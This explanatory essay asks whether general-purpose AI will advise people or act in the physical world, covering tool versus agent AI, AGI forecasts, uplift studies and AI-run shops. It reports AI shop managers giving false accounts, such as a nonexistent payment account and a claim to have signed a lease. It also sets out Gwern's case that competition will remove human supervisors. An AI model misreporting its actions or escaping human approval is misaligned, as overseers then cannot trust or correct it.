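# Will General-Purpose AI Answer Questions or Act in the Physical World?

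## What it means for an AI to answer, to advise and to act

A general-purpose AI system is a computer program that can handle many kinds of task, such as translating a letter, explaining a tax form and writing software. Most people first met these systems as chatbots, which take a question and return text. Developers have since connected the models behind chatbots to web browsers, programming tools and, on a much smaller scale, robots, so a system that could once only explain how to do a job can now sometimes do it. People disagree about how far this shift will go, and their debate is hard to follow without defining some terms, because they use words like "agent" and "general intelligence" to mean quite different things.

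When a washing machine will not drain, an AI system could help its owner in four ways. If the owner types a question, the system can reply that the usual cause is a blocked pump filter and explain where the filter is and how to clean it. If the owner points a phone camera at the machine, the system can guide the repair, telling them to put a towel down, open the flap at the bottom, turn the cap slowly and wait for the water to run out. It can also do the parts of the job that happen on computers, such as reading the error code over the home network, checking the warranty, ordering a new pump and booking a technician. Finally, it can do the whole job by controlling a robot that opens the flap, drains the water, pulls a sock out of the filter and runs a rinse to check the result.

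An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions and leaves every action to people. An oracle is enough to produce the typed explanation. A *tool AI* works out the best action and shows it to a user instead of carrying it out. For example, it might compare cleaning the filter, replacing the pump and calling the manufacturer, then list the cheapest likely fix first. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, observing the results as it goes. The program that orders the pump is a *software agent* because it acts only within computers; a courier still has to deliver the pump and a technician has to install it. The robot is an agent with *actuators*, parts such as motors, grippers and robot arms that turn commands into physical movement.

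Live guidance through the phone fits these terms least well. The system never touches the machine, so judged by its output, it is a tool. But it observes what the owner has done, chooses the next instruction accordingly and continues until the water drains. This is how an agent works, except that the owner's hands replace the actuators. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that mainly argues that competition will favour agents, describes a similar effect in navigation apps, where many drivers follow the displayed routes and so change the traffic that the app predicts.

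### Karnofsky's two steps, and Yudkowsky's reply

The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He used it when explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that the institute took for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent.

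On his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. In symbols, this step is A′ = argmax P(A, D). The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its probable intermediate effects and other actions that scored well, whereas the agent executes the action.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to see another, or ignore it. The program isn't rewarded for getting the user to drive a particular way, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user. A self-driving car could start with the same route and then drive it.

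Karnofsky also separated his tool from the oracles that the institute's researchers discussed. They tended to picture an oracle as an agent in a box, a system with goals of its own that people confine to answering questions, or else as a system with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully. A tool in his sense has no overarching goal. It also treats its data as fixed. If more data would improve the answer, it can display that fact and leave the collecting to someone else, or to a small set of actions that its programmers have cleared in advance. (Other researchers have since worked out detailed designs for keeping a powerful oracle safe.)

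Karnofsky's argument depended mainly on the claim that, in nearly all existing software, a programmer can separate the calculation from what follows it, and so can have the program display its result instead of acting on it. He thought intelligence in general probably worked this way, though he said he was not highly confident. If he was right, programmers could choose whether to make an AI a tool or an agent, and people could have most of the benefit of a very capable AI while taking every action themselves.

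Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that finding good plans requires much of what makes a system an agent. Google Maps can look up the distances in its road network, but a system that answers open questions of the form "how do I do this?" has no such map. It needs a predictive model of the world, a model of what the user wants, and a clever way to search among possible actions, since it cannot check them all. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers can calculate the exact result of any sequence of turns, yet they needed decades of mathematics and programming to produce a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that could beat such results would have to do original research and write its own code. Yudkowsky expected a machine that prints its plan and one that carries it out to be far more alike in their internal workings than in their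 outward behavior.

He also doubted that the display step was as harmless as it sounded. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read, so the program must select what to tell the user. A system that selects its words by their predicted effect on a listener is already acting on that listener. He also rejected Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Cars apply stability control without waiting for the driver's approval, and factory robots weld without first proposing each weld to a worker.

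Later systems partly support both positions. The language model behind a chatbot can display a plan, and the same model can execute it once a developer gives it access to a computer's command line, which is the separable step Karnofsky described. The use of one model for both fits Yudkowsky's remark about the insides. But the ease of switching weakens Karnofsky's case on safety, because a later programmer can change the setting an earlier one chose.

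The scheme gives execution a single line, which leaves a gap for physical work that neither man dwelt on. One line is about right for ordering a pump, since the program sends a request to a shop and the step is over. Taking out a filter requires a long run of small movements, each dependent on what the cameras and force sensors registered a moment before. The cap may be stuck or the flap may open the other way, so the robot has to keep calculating throughout. Building a robot that works in someone's kitchen is therefore a separate engineering problem, even though turning a tool into a software agent can be a modest change to a program.

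### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Most forecasts about AI and work concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the work people do. The definitions in use differ on whether physical work counts.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The words "highly autonomous" exclude a system that only answers questions, however good its answers are. The definition does not specify whether the system needs a body. If desk work accounts for more than half of the economic value of all work, a system with no robot could qualify, but the charter does not explain how to measure that share. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does not seem to regard robots as essential. In September 2026 he hinted that the company's new software model, Astra, might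 open the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI in a way that excludes both primarily physical occupations and the physical tasks within other occupations. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every "primarily non-physical occupation", and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The definition therefore excludes a plumber's job entirely, and it covers an architect's job except for physical tasks such as walking around the building site.

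By contrast, the question about the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts on public questions, includes a robotic test. Besides passing tests of conversation, general knowledge and programming, the system has to assemble a detailed scale model of a car, given suitable actuators and instructions written for people. One successful demonstration is enough, so the test requires very little reliability, and it sets no limit on cost.

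AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two milestones, both of which include manual work. High-level machine intelligence arrives when AI can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to define AGI without a body. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A planner cannot choose a feasible path across a building without knowing the headroom and how much weight the floor will bear, and a path that works for a child-sized robot may not work for one the size of a truck. To the objection that AGI could mean high-level reasoning, with steering and gripping left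 to robotics, they reply that the same logic would allow vision and language to be removed too, until only abstract reasoning remained, and that early AI research failed by oversimplifying in this way.

That answer shows that the boundary is partly a matter of choice, but not that it has to include a body. Their other argument is that AGI has no accepted test, so they expect most discerning researchers to stay unconvinced until an AI has successfully controlled a robot in uncontrolled, everyday conditions for a long time. One small poll fits that expectation so far. In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, using a definition of AGI that mentions only intellectual tasks. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that only 22.3% thought AGI already existed, while another 24.3% expected it within two years.

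### How the definition moves the date

Adding physical work to a definition of general-purpose AI either makes the forecast date later or leaves it unchanged. The probability that AI can do the required mental work and robots can do the required physical work by a given year is at most the smaller of the two separate probabilities. If each had a 50% chance of happening by 2045 and they were independent, the chance of both by 2045 would be 25%, and it would not reach 50% until some later year. They are probably correlated, since an AI that is good at engineering should help to design robots, and a stronger correlation would mean a smaller delay.

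In an interview described in IBTimes UK's *'Human Employment Will Go Away'*, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal forecast of broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027. He expected physical jobs to last longer because companies would first have to learn to build robots in the billions. His forecast puts AGI about a year away if the term covers only intellectual work, but if machines must have taken over physical jobs, the date depends on how fast factories can grow.

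The large surveys do not clearly show the same pattern of early dates for minds and late dates for minds plus bodies. AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of all occupations by 2098.

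The definitions do not support reading those 56 years as the time robots need to catch up, because "every task" already includes physical work such as roofing and nursing. Read literally, the definitions imply that once AI can do every task better and more cheaply, it can do every occupation, so full automation should come at about the same time. According to Portfolio, the survey leaves the width of the gap unexplained but suggests that the different definitions and ways of asking may account for part of it. Respondents may think of keyboard work when they read "task" and of everything a worker does, including physical work, when they read "occupation", but this is a guess that cannot be tested with the published medians.

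AI Impacts wrote that the two questions in its 2023 round got very different answers "as always". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the difference in that round at more than 69 years and treats it as an effect of framing. The review also describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than AI Impacts' "every task better and more cheaply". If specialists can substitute one definition for the other, a respondent with a few minutes for each question may well do the same.

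In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, expected this in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, was 2047. The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work but produced a later date than AI Impacts' milestone, which includes it. This difference doesn't show how including physical work affects forecasts, because the institute also asks about a product on the market and agreement among experts, and its date is conditional. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% of 75%), so their unconditional even-odds date lies between those years.

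The AI Impacts dates are uncertain in any case. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, the analysis included 1,580 of them, and AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, and opinion has been changing fast. The forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The trend toward earlier dates is probably more informative than any single date. None of the forecasts here isolates physical work. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question twice, once with manual tasks included and once without.

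### The position in late 2026

AI systems already act in software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes research staff at leading AI companies who delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some who delegate all of their coding. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it is the kind of firm most likely to adopt such systems early. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from elsewhere, including the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

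Evidence from more ordinary jobs shows a similar trend, with lower success rates. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030, at a quality they call minimally sufficient.

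All of those tasks are text-based. Genewein and colleagues, who write about AI beyond the human level, also exclude progress in general robotics from their scope in a footnote, though they grant that how AI interacts with the world will matter greatly. So for the washing machine, there is now a good deal of evidence on how well an AI can find the fault and order the part. Who or what will take the filter out is still an open question, and for now the owner usually does it.

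## What happens when people carry out an AI's advice

If a chatbot tells someone that their washing machine's pump filter is probably blocked, they still have to get the filter out. Even when the answer is right, several things can go wrong before the machine drains. If such problems were rare, a willing person advised by a good question-answering AI would achieve nearly as much as a skilled robot.

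### From the screen to the hands

The owner of a broken washing machine first has to ask the AI a useful question. "My washing machine is broken" will get a long list of possible faults, whereas mentioning that the drum is full of water and the pump is humming narrows the list to a few. But an owner who knows little about washing machines may not realise that the hum is relevant, and so may not mention it.

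Next, the owner has to understand the reply and match it to the object in front of them. "Turn the drain cap" doesn't help much if they see two caps. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, because a chatbot, unlike a printed manual, can rephrase its answer as often as the owner asks.

Then the owner has to do the work, which takes *tacit knowledge*, the knowledge a person uses in doing something but cannot fully put into words. Someone who has taken out a hundred filters can feel whether a stiff plastic cap is about to turn or snap, but would struggle to write down the difference. Beginners mostly get this knowledge by watching someone and then practising.

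Some tacit knowledge is mental rather than manual, and a language model may be able to put it into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested this with tutoring. Novice tutors received different written versions of what expert tutors know, some produced by a language model, and each novice replied to five conversations in which a student had just made a mistake. A tutor's reply is text, so a novice can apply good written guidelines directly, whereas a beginner who reads a guideline about a stiff cap still has to find out how the cap feels.

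The owner also has to notice errors. The chatbot may have described a different model of machine, or the owner may have screwed the cap back on crooked, so it leaks at the next wash. An experienced repairer would probably catch both, but a beginner whose machine still doesn't work often can't tell whether the instruction was wrong or they made a mistake following it.

Finally, the owner has to report back, because the system can correct only the problems it has information about. A typed message leaves out whatever the owner didn't think to mention. A phone camera helps if the owner points it at the right thing.

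An example with invented numbers shows why noticing and reporting failures matters. Suppose the advice is always correct, and the owner has a 90% chance each of asking well, understanding the reply and doing the work properly. The first attempt then succeeds 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the owner detects and reports 90% of failures and gets one fresh attempt, overall success rises to 91%. If the owner detects and reports only 30%, it rises to 79%. Even the higher figure is optimistic, because it assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, and someone who lacks the manual skill will tend to fail in the same way again.

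### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers call the improvement in people's performance on a task when an AI helps them *uplift*. Most studies of uplift in biology have tested written plans or information retrieval. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured it in hands-on laboratory work, because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could teach untrained people skills with dangerous uses.

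The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, trained them for four hours in using language models, and then randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks, which together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set goals but gave no instructions apart from safety training, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

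The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The results for single tasks were somewhat better for the models. In cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy outside the body, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. A gap that large in the models' favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the models had no effect. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with models also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

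After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose to pool the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect (1) and some harm (below 1), so the result does not establish even a small benefit, though it is evidence against a very large one.

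The trial also had less statistical power than its size suggests. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core tasks, and outside forecasters had guessed 12% and 27%. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The headline result therefore can't rule out that the models gave a useful amount of help.

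A lack of manual skill only partly explains the novices' results. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. Participants did much worse at molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA. The models often gave them wrong sequences and wrong materials for this task, and the novices didn't know enough to notice. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate.

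Tacit knowledge does seem to have mattered elsewhere. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and the researchers suggest that people learn clean technique and what healthy cells look like more easily from a demonstration than from text. Participants with models sent them 23 messages a day on average, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, so the models had only these beginners' descriptions to go on.

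Heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because people chose how much to use them, and someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help. The participants' opinions are more informative. Between the second week and the eighth, people who had the models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

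All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and both the models and how people use them have changed since. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so a novice starting from nothing would have had a harder time. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of what AI could enable.

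### Programming a robot dog, with help and without it

An AI's advice is easier to carry out when the task is programming, because a language model can write the code itself and the person only has to run it and see what happens. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much AI helps people with programming that controls physical movement. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the other had only the internet.

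The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. They then had to connect a laptop to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write their own program for steering it. The hardest task was to make the robot find the ball and bring it back with nobody steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team 361. Most of the advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect advice online, abandoned the easiest connection method and was still stuck at lunch, so the organisers gave it a hint. Without the hint, the gap might have been larger.

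Claude didn't help with everything. The team without it was quicker to write a steering program and to work out how to track the robot's position, though its program sent the operator only occasional still pictures, while the other team's sent live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. That team also mistakenly told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Members of both teams guessed that the people without Claude would do better on a quiz about the software they had used, which suggests that the team with Claude saved some of its time by learning less.

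Before that day, the organisers had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could do the tasks alone. It failed at the first step, connecting to the robot. In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a second phase in which a newer model, Opus 4.7, worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task. The researcher was still a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve or carry out a step before the process continues, but did none of the robotics work.

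| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the four tasks both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Time on all five programming tasks | did not finish | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | no | no | no |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. Much of its code worked on the first try. According to Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills, so the gain came from general progress.

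The comparison doesn't show how much the people slowed the work down, because Anthropic both removed the team and replaced the model between the phases. A team working with Opus 4.7 would presumably also have taken much less than 181 minutes, but nobody tested this. The experiment had only two teams, on one day, and all eight people worked for Anthropic, whose model was being tested. They used Claude every day, so the team without it was probably more disoriented than other people would have been.

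The timed work was also all programming. The robot came with built-in software for walking, so Opus 4.7 never had to control the legs, and general models need other methods for that kind of low-level control. Opus 4.7 failed the one task that required fine physical control, which was pushing the ball back to the start. People with a hand controller and a little practice could do this by watching how the ball rolled and correcting each push. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball, but its pushes were too clumsy to return it, and the August teams' programs had also failed. One Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, so the task was possible with the same kind of robot. Ilie and colleagues think current versions of Claude could probably manage it with more time and better supporting software.

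### When the model gives the orders

In the laboratory and the warehouse, people had a goal and asked a model for help. In *AI-directed human labour*, the roles are reversed. The model has the goal, plans the work, and directs people to do the physical parts. A software agent can then do some of what a robot could, without anyone having to build the robot.

In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with people doing the physical work. The shop, called Project Vend, had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, answered customers and could request physical help by email. Staff from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge. The shop lost money, and Anthropic blamed the model's decisions. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into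 discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist, and at one point it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) went better. It used newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and instructions that forced the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but people still had to deliver goods, stack shelves and rescue the model from awkward situations with customers. In one case, the model was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

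Andon Labs has since moved the idea from the office to a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs mainly on a Claude model. It handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). One of the founders describes Andon Labs' operations as having no human "decision-makers", but Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs itself formally employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay.

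The agent runs the shop remotely and can ask the staff for photographs to see it. Working this way leads to some odd mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, the agent had trouble with a website's list of countries while looking for a painter and tried to hire one in Afghanistan. It also claimed to have signed the lease, though the law required a human to do that. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, adds that the agent ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few people for busy weekends. By then, the shop had lost about $13,000. The agent calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. That looks optimistic, because rent alone comes to about $250 a day and the rest would hardly cover two full-time wages, let alone stock.

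In August 2026, the agent took part in dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the agent had lost track of the attendance policy it had written and that someone had to remind it. HR Katha's *AI manager fires first human employee at experimental San Francisco store* (2026) reports that the agent recommended ending the contract, although both headlines say it fired the worker. Andon Labs is the legal employer, so the company presumably took the final step.

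Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026, is the clearest example of the mistakes an AI manager makes when it can't see the workplace. An agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity contract, obtained the food permits and advertised for baristas. In its first week of ordering stock, it bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the egg story from Andon Labs' account, along with an order for 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that the agent also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The agent also messages staff outside working hours, which is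 frowned on in Swedish workplaces.

The baristas were skilled and could see at once that the plan was wrong, but the novices in the laboratory trial often could not. AI direction probably works best with workers like the baristas, who can correct the model as well as follow its instructions. But a model that depends on experienced workers to catch its errors reduces the need for expertise less than the word "direction" implies.

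AI management hasn't saved the café money either. By May, the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. In November, it was still unprofitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in, even before baristas' wages. Andon Labs set up these businesses as experiments, and a human manager might also have failed to make money with the same sites and customers drawn by novelty. The businesses are therefore poor evidence on whether AI management is profitable, but better evidence on which jobs still need people.

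### A tenfold gain from better instructions

Some researchers expect AI-directed labour to become important far beyond a few unusual shops. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes it as the first of three stages of very fast industrial growth, followed by robot factories and then very small machines. This first stage needs advances only in AI's mental abilities, so it could begin before good robots exist.

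In this stage, manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch their work and advise each of them in real time. It would also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and it would coordinate many people on complicated projects. This is like the live phone guidance in the washing machine example, except that the camera is always on and the worker doesn't have to decide what to report.

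Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, from three gains multiplied together. Advice would make the average worker about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. Better planning would roughly triple firms' productivity, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The number of manual workers would double as people whose desk jobs AI had taken over moved to manual work. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

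Some of the three gains are more reliable than others. The third, from doubling the number of workers, has nothing to do with advice, and without it the estimate falls to a factor of six. Twice as many workers would also need more tools, vehicles and workspace to produce twice as much. The first two gains probably overlap, since top firms are ahead partly because they employ better workers.

The estimated gain per worker also assumes that an AI can tell people, as they work, how to do what the best workers do. It can surely tell them some of this, such as the order of steps or where to put the materials, but it can't give them strength or practised hands. The closest measurement, Hong and colleagues' factor of 1.42, is for novices' chance of finishing a task rather than the output of trained workers. Its interval ranges from a decrease to more than a doubling, so it neither confirms nor refutes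 a factor of two. The trial also didn't test continuous monitoring, since participants had to take and upload their own photographs. Forethought itself expects the pace to depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt, and many workers may refuse to wear a camera all day.

### Whether help comes before autonomy

In its account of the first robot-dog experiment, Anthropic claims that "uplift often precedes autonomy", meaning that models can often soon do alone what they now help people do. Its example is programming, where people once asked models for help with pieces of code and now give them whole tasks. If the claim holds for physical work, studies of how well people do such work with a model's advice can give an early indication of what machines will soon do by themselves.

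Project Fetch mostly supports the idea that models help people with a task before they can do it alone. In August 2025, Claude could not do the programming alone but roughly halved the time of the people who used it. Ten months later, a newer version, Opus 4.7, did all five programming tasks alone in about 12 minutes. Two of the tasks did not fit the pattern. The team with Claude had been slower than the other team at writing a steering program and at tracking the robot's position, yet Opus 4.7 later did both at least ten times as fast as either team. There was only one team on each side, so those two results may be noise. But they suggest that when a small study finds that a model doesn't speed people up, this is only weak evidence that models are far from doing the task alone.

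The laboratory trial is a harder test because the participants did the physical work with their own hands. The people programming the robot read, typed and ran code, all of which a model can do once it has access to a computer, and the robot was already there to carry out the commands. Even if a 2026 model gave perfect advice and every novice in the laboratory succeeded, which would be an enormous uplift, the model still could not pick up a pipette. To work there autonomously, it would also need laboratory robots, and we can't learn from a study of advice how soon those will be good enough.

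A machine can also do a job before it advises people on how to do it. The welding robots that Yudkowsky mentioned in his reply to Karnofsky weld without first having coached human welders, and an automated laboratory could likewise grow cells without ever having taught a beginner. So the claim is a reasonable guide only to the parts of a job that pass through a computer. The AI-run shops fit this division, since between the office fridge in 2025 and Andon Market in 2026, the models took on hiring staff, finding contractors and scheduling shifts, while people continued to stack the shelves.

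## The argument that competition favours systems that act

Anthropic and Andon Labs let models run shops as experiments, but most companies that let an AI act want to do better than rivals whose staff still carry out every step. The best-known argument that competition would favour AIs that act is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. He was responding to Karnofsky's idea that people could have most of the benefit of advanced AI while taking every action themselves.

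Gwern thought such an arrangement would not last. He expected people who used agents to outcompete people who used tools, because agents deliver results without waiting for a human. He also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data, methods and experiments learns better than one that uses what it is given.

### Results instead of advice

Gwern argues that people rarely want information for its own sake. Someone using a navigation app wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. An investor wants money, and even excellent advice is of little use if the stock will be cheap for only a few microseconds. The owner of the washing machine wants clean clothes, and has to learn about pump filters only because nothing else in the house can clean one.

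One of his commercial examples is YouTube's recommendation system. An earlier version predicted which video a person would watch next. Its replacement used *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. This let it take account of what viewers did later as well as their next click. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. The example is good evidence that companies gain by optimising for consequences, but it also shows that a system can do this just by displaying a list on a screen. Both versions only suggested videos, and viewers chose what to click.

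### How much a person slows the process

The economic argument depends more heavily on speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes S times as fast, where

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

This follows from taking the old time as 1. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p, the improved part now takes p/s, and S is the old time divided by the new time. Increasing s doesn't shorten the unchanged part, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

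Gwern applies the law to automated share trading. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each decision, p is 0.5 and even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. A competitor can avoid this limit by removing the supervisor.

Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. In an invented example, a program needs nine seconds to prepare a decision and a person needs one second to approve it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If a later program prepares the decision in 0.09 seconds, approval takes more than nine-tenths of the total time, and removing the person makes the process about 12 times as fast.

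This argument concerns the delay before a single decision. A company that only needs more decisions per day can hire more supervisors to work in parallel, which costs money but adds no delay. The argument is therefore strongest where a late answer is worthless, as in trading, and weaker in cases such as mortgage applications, where the customer can wait an hour.

To apply the formula to manual work, suppose that 30% of the time on a repair goes on thinking, such as finding the fault and looking up the part, and 70% goes on moving and handling things. An adviser that makes all the thinking instant gives S = 1/0.7, or 1.43. A machine that thinks no faster than the repairer but handles things twice as fast gives S = 1/(0.3 + 0.35), or 1.54. Doubling the speed of the physical work therefore saves more time than perfect advice, and once the advice is very good, nearly all the time left to save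 is in the physical work.

The 30% is only an assumption, and the share varies a lot between jobs. The law also assumes a fixed amount of work, but good advice can remove some of it. For example, an owner who learns straight away that the filter is blocked doesn't need to take out the pump.

### When the person makes the result worse

Gwern doubts that people, who are slower than the machine, will stay useful for long by catching its mistakes. His best evidence is advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level did well by choosing among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing the openings.

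His other example, aviation, is weaker. He notes that human error causes most airline accidents and that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer overall. But accident figures leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. Chess also suits machines unusually well because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. In a Stockholm café, by contrast, baristas still contributed a good deal when they told their AI manager that eggs would explode in the oven.

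Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters can slow or even stop the adoption of agents. In 2012, for example, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a firm with enough human oversight to prevent it would have been too slow to make money. He claims that competitive pressure never goes away, so buyers will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

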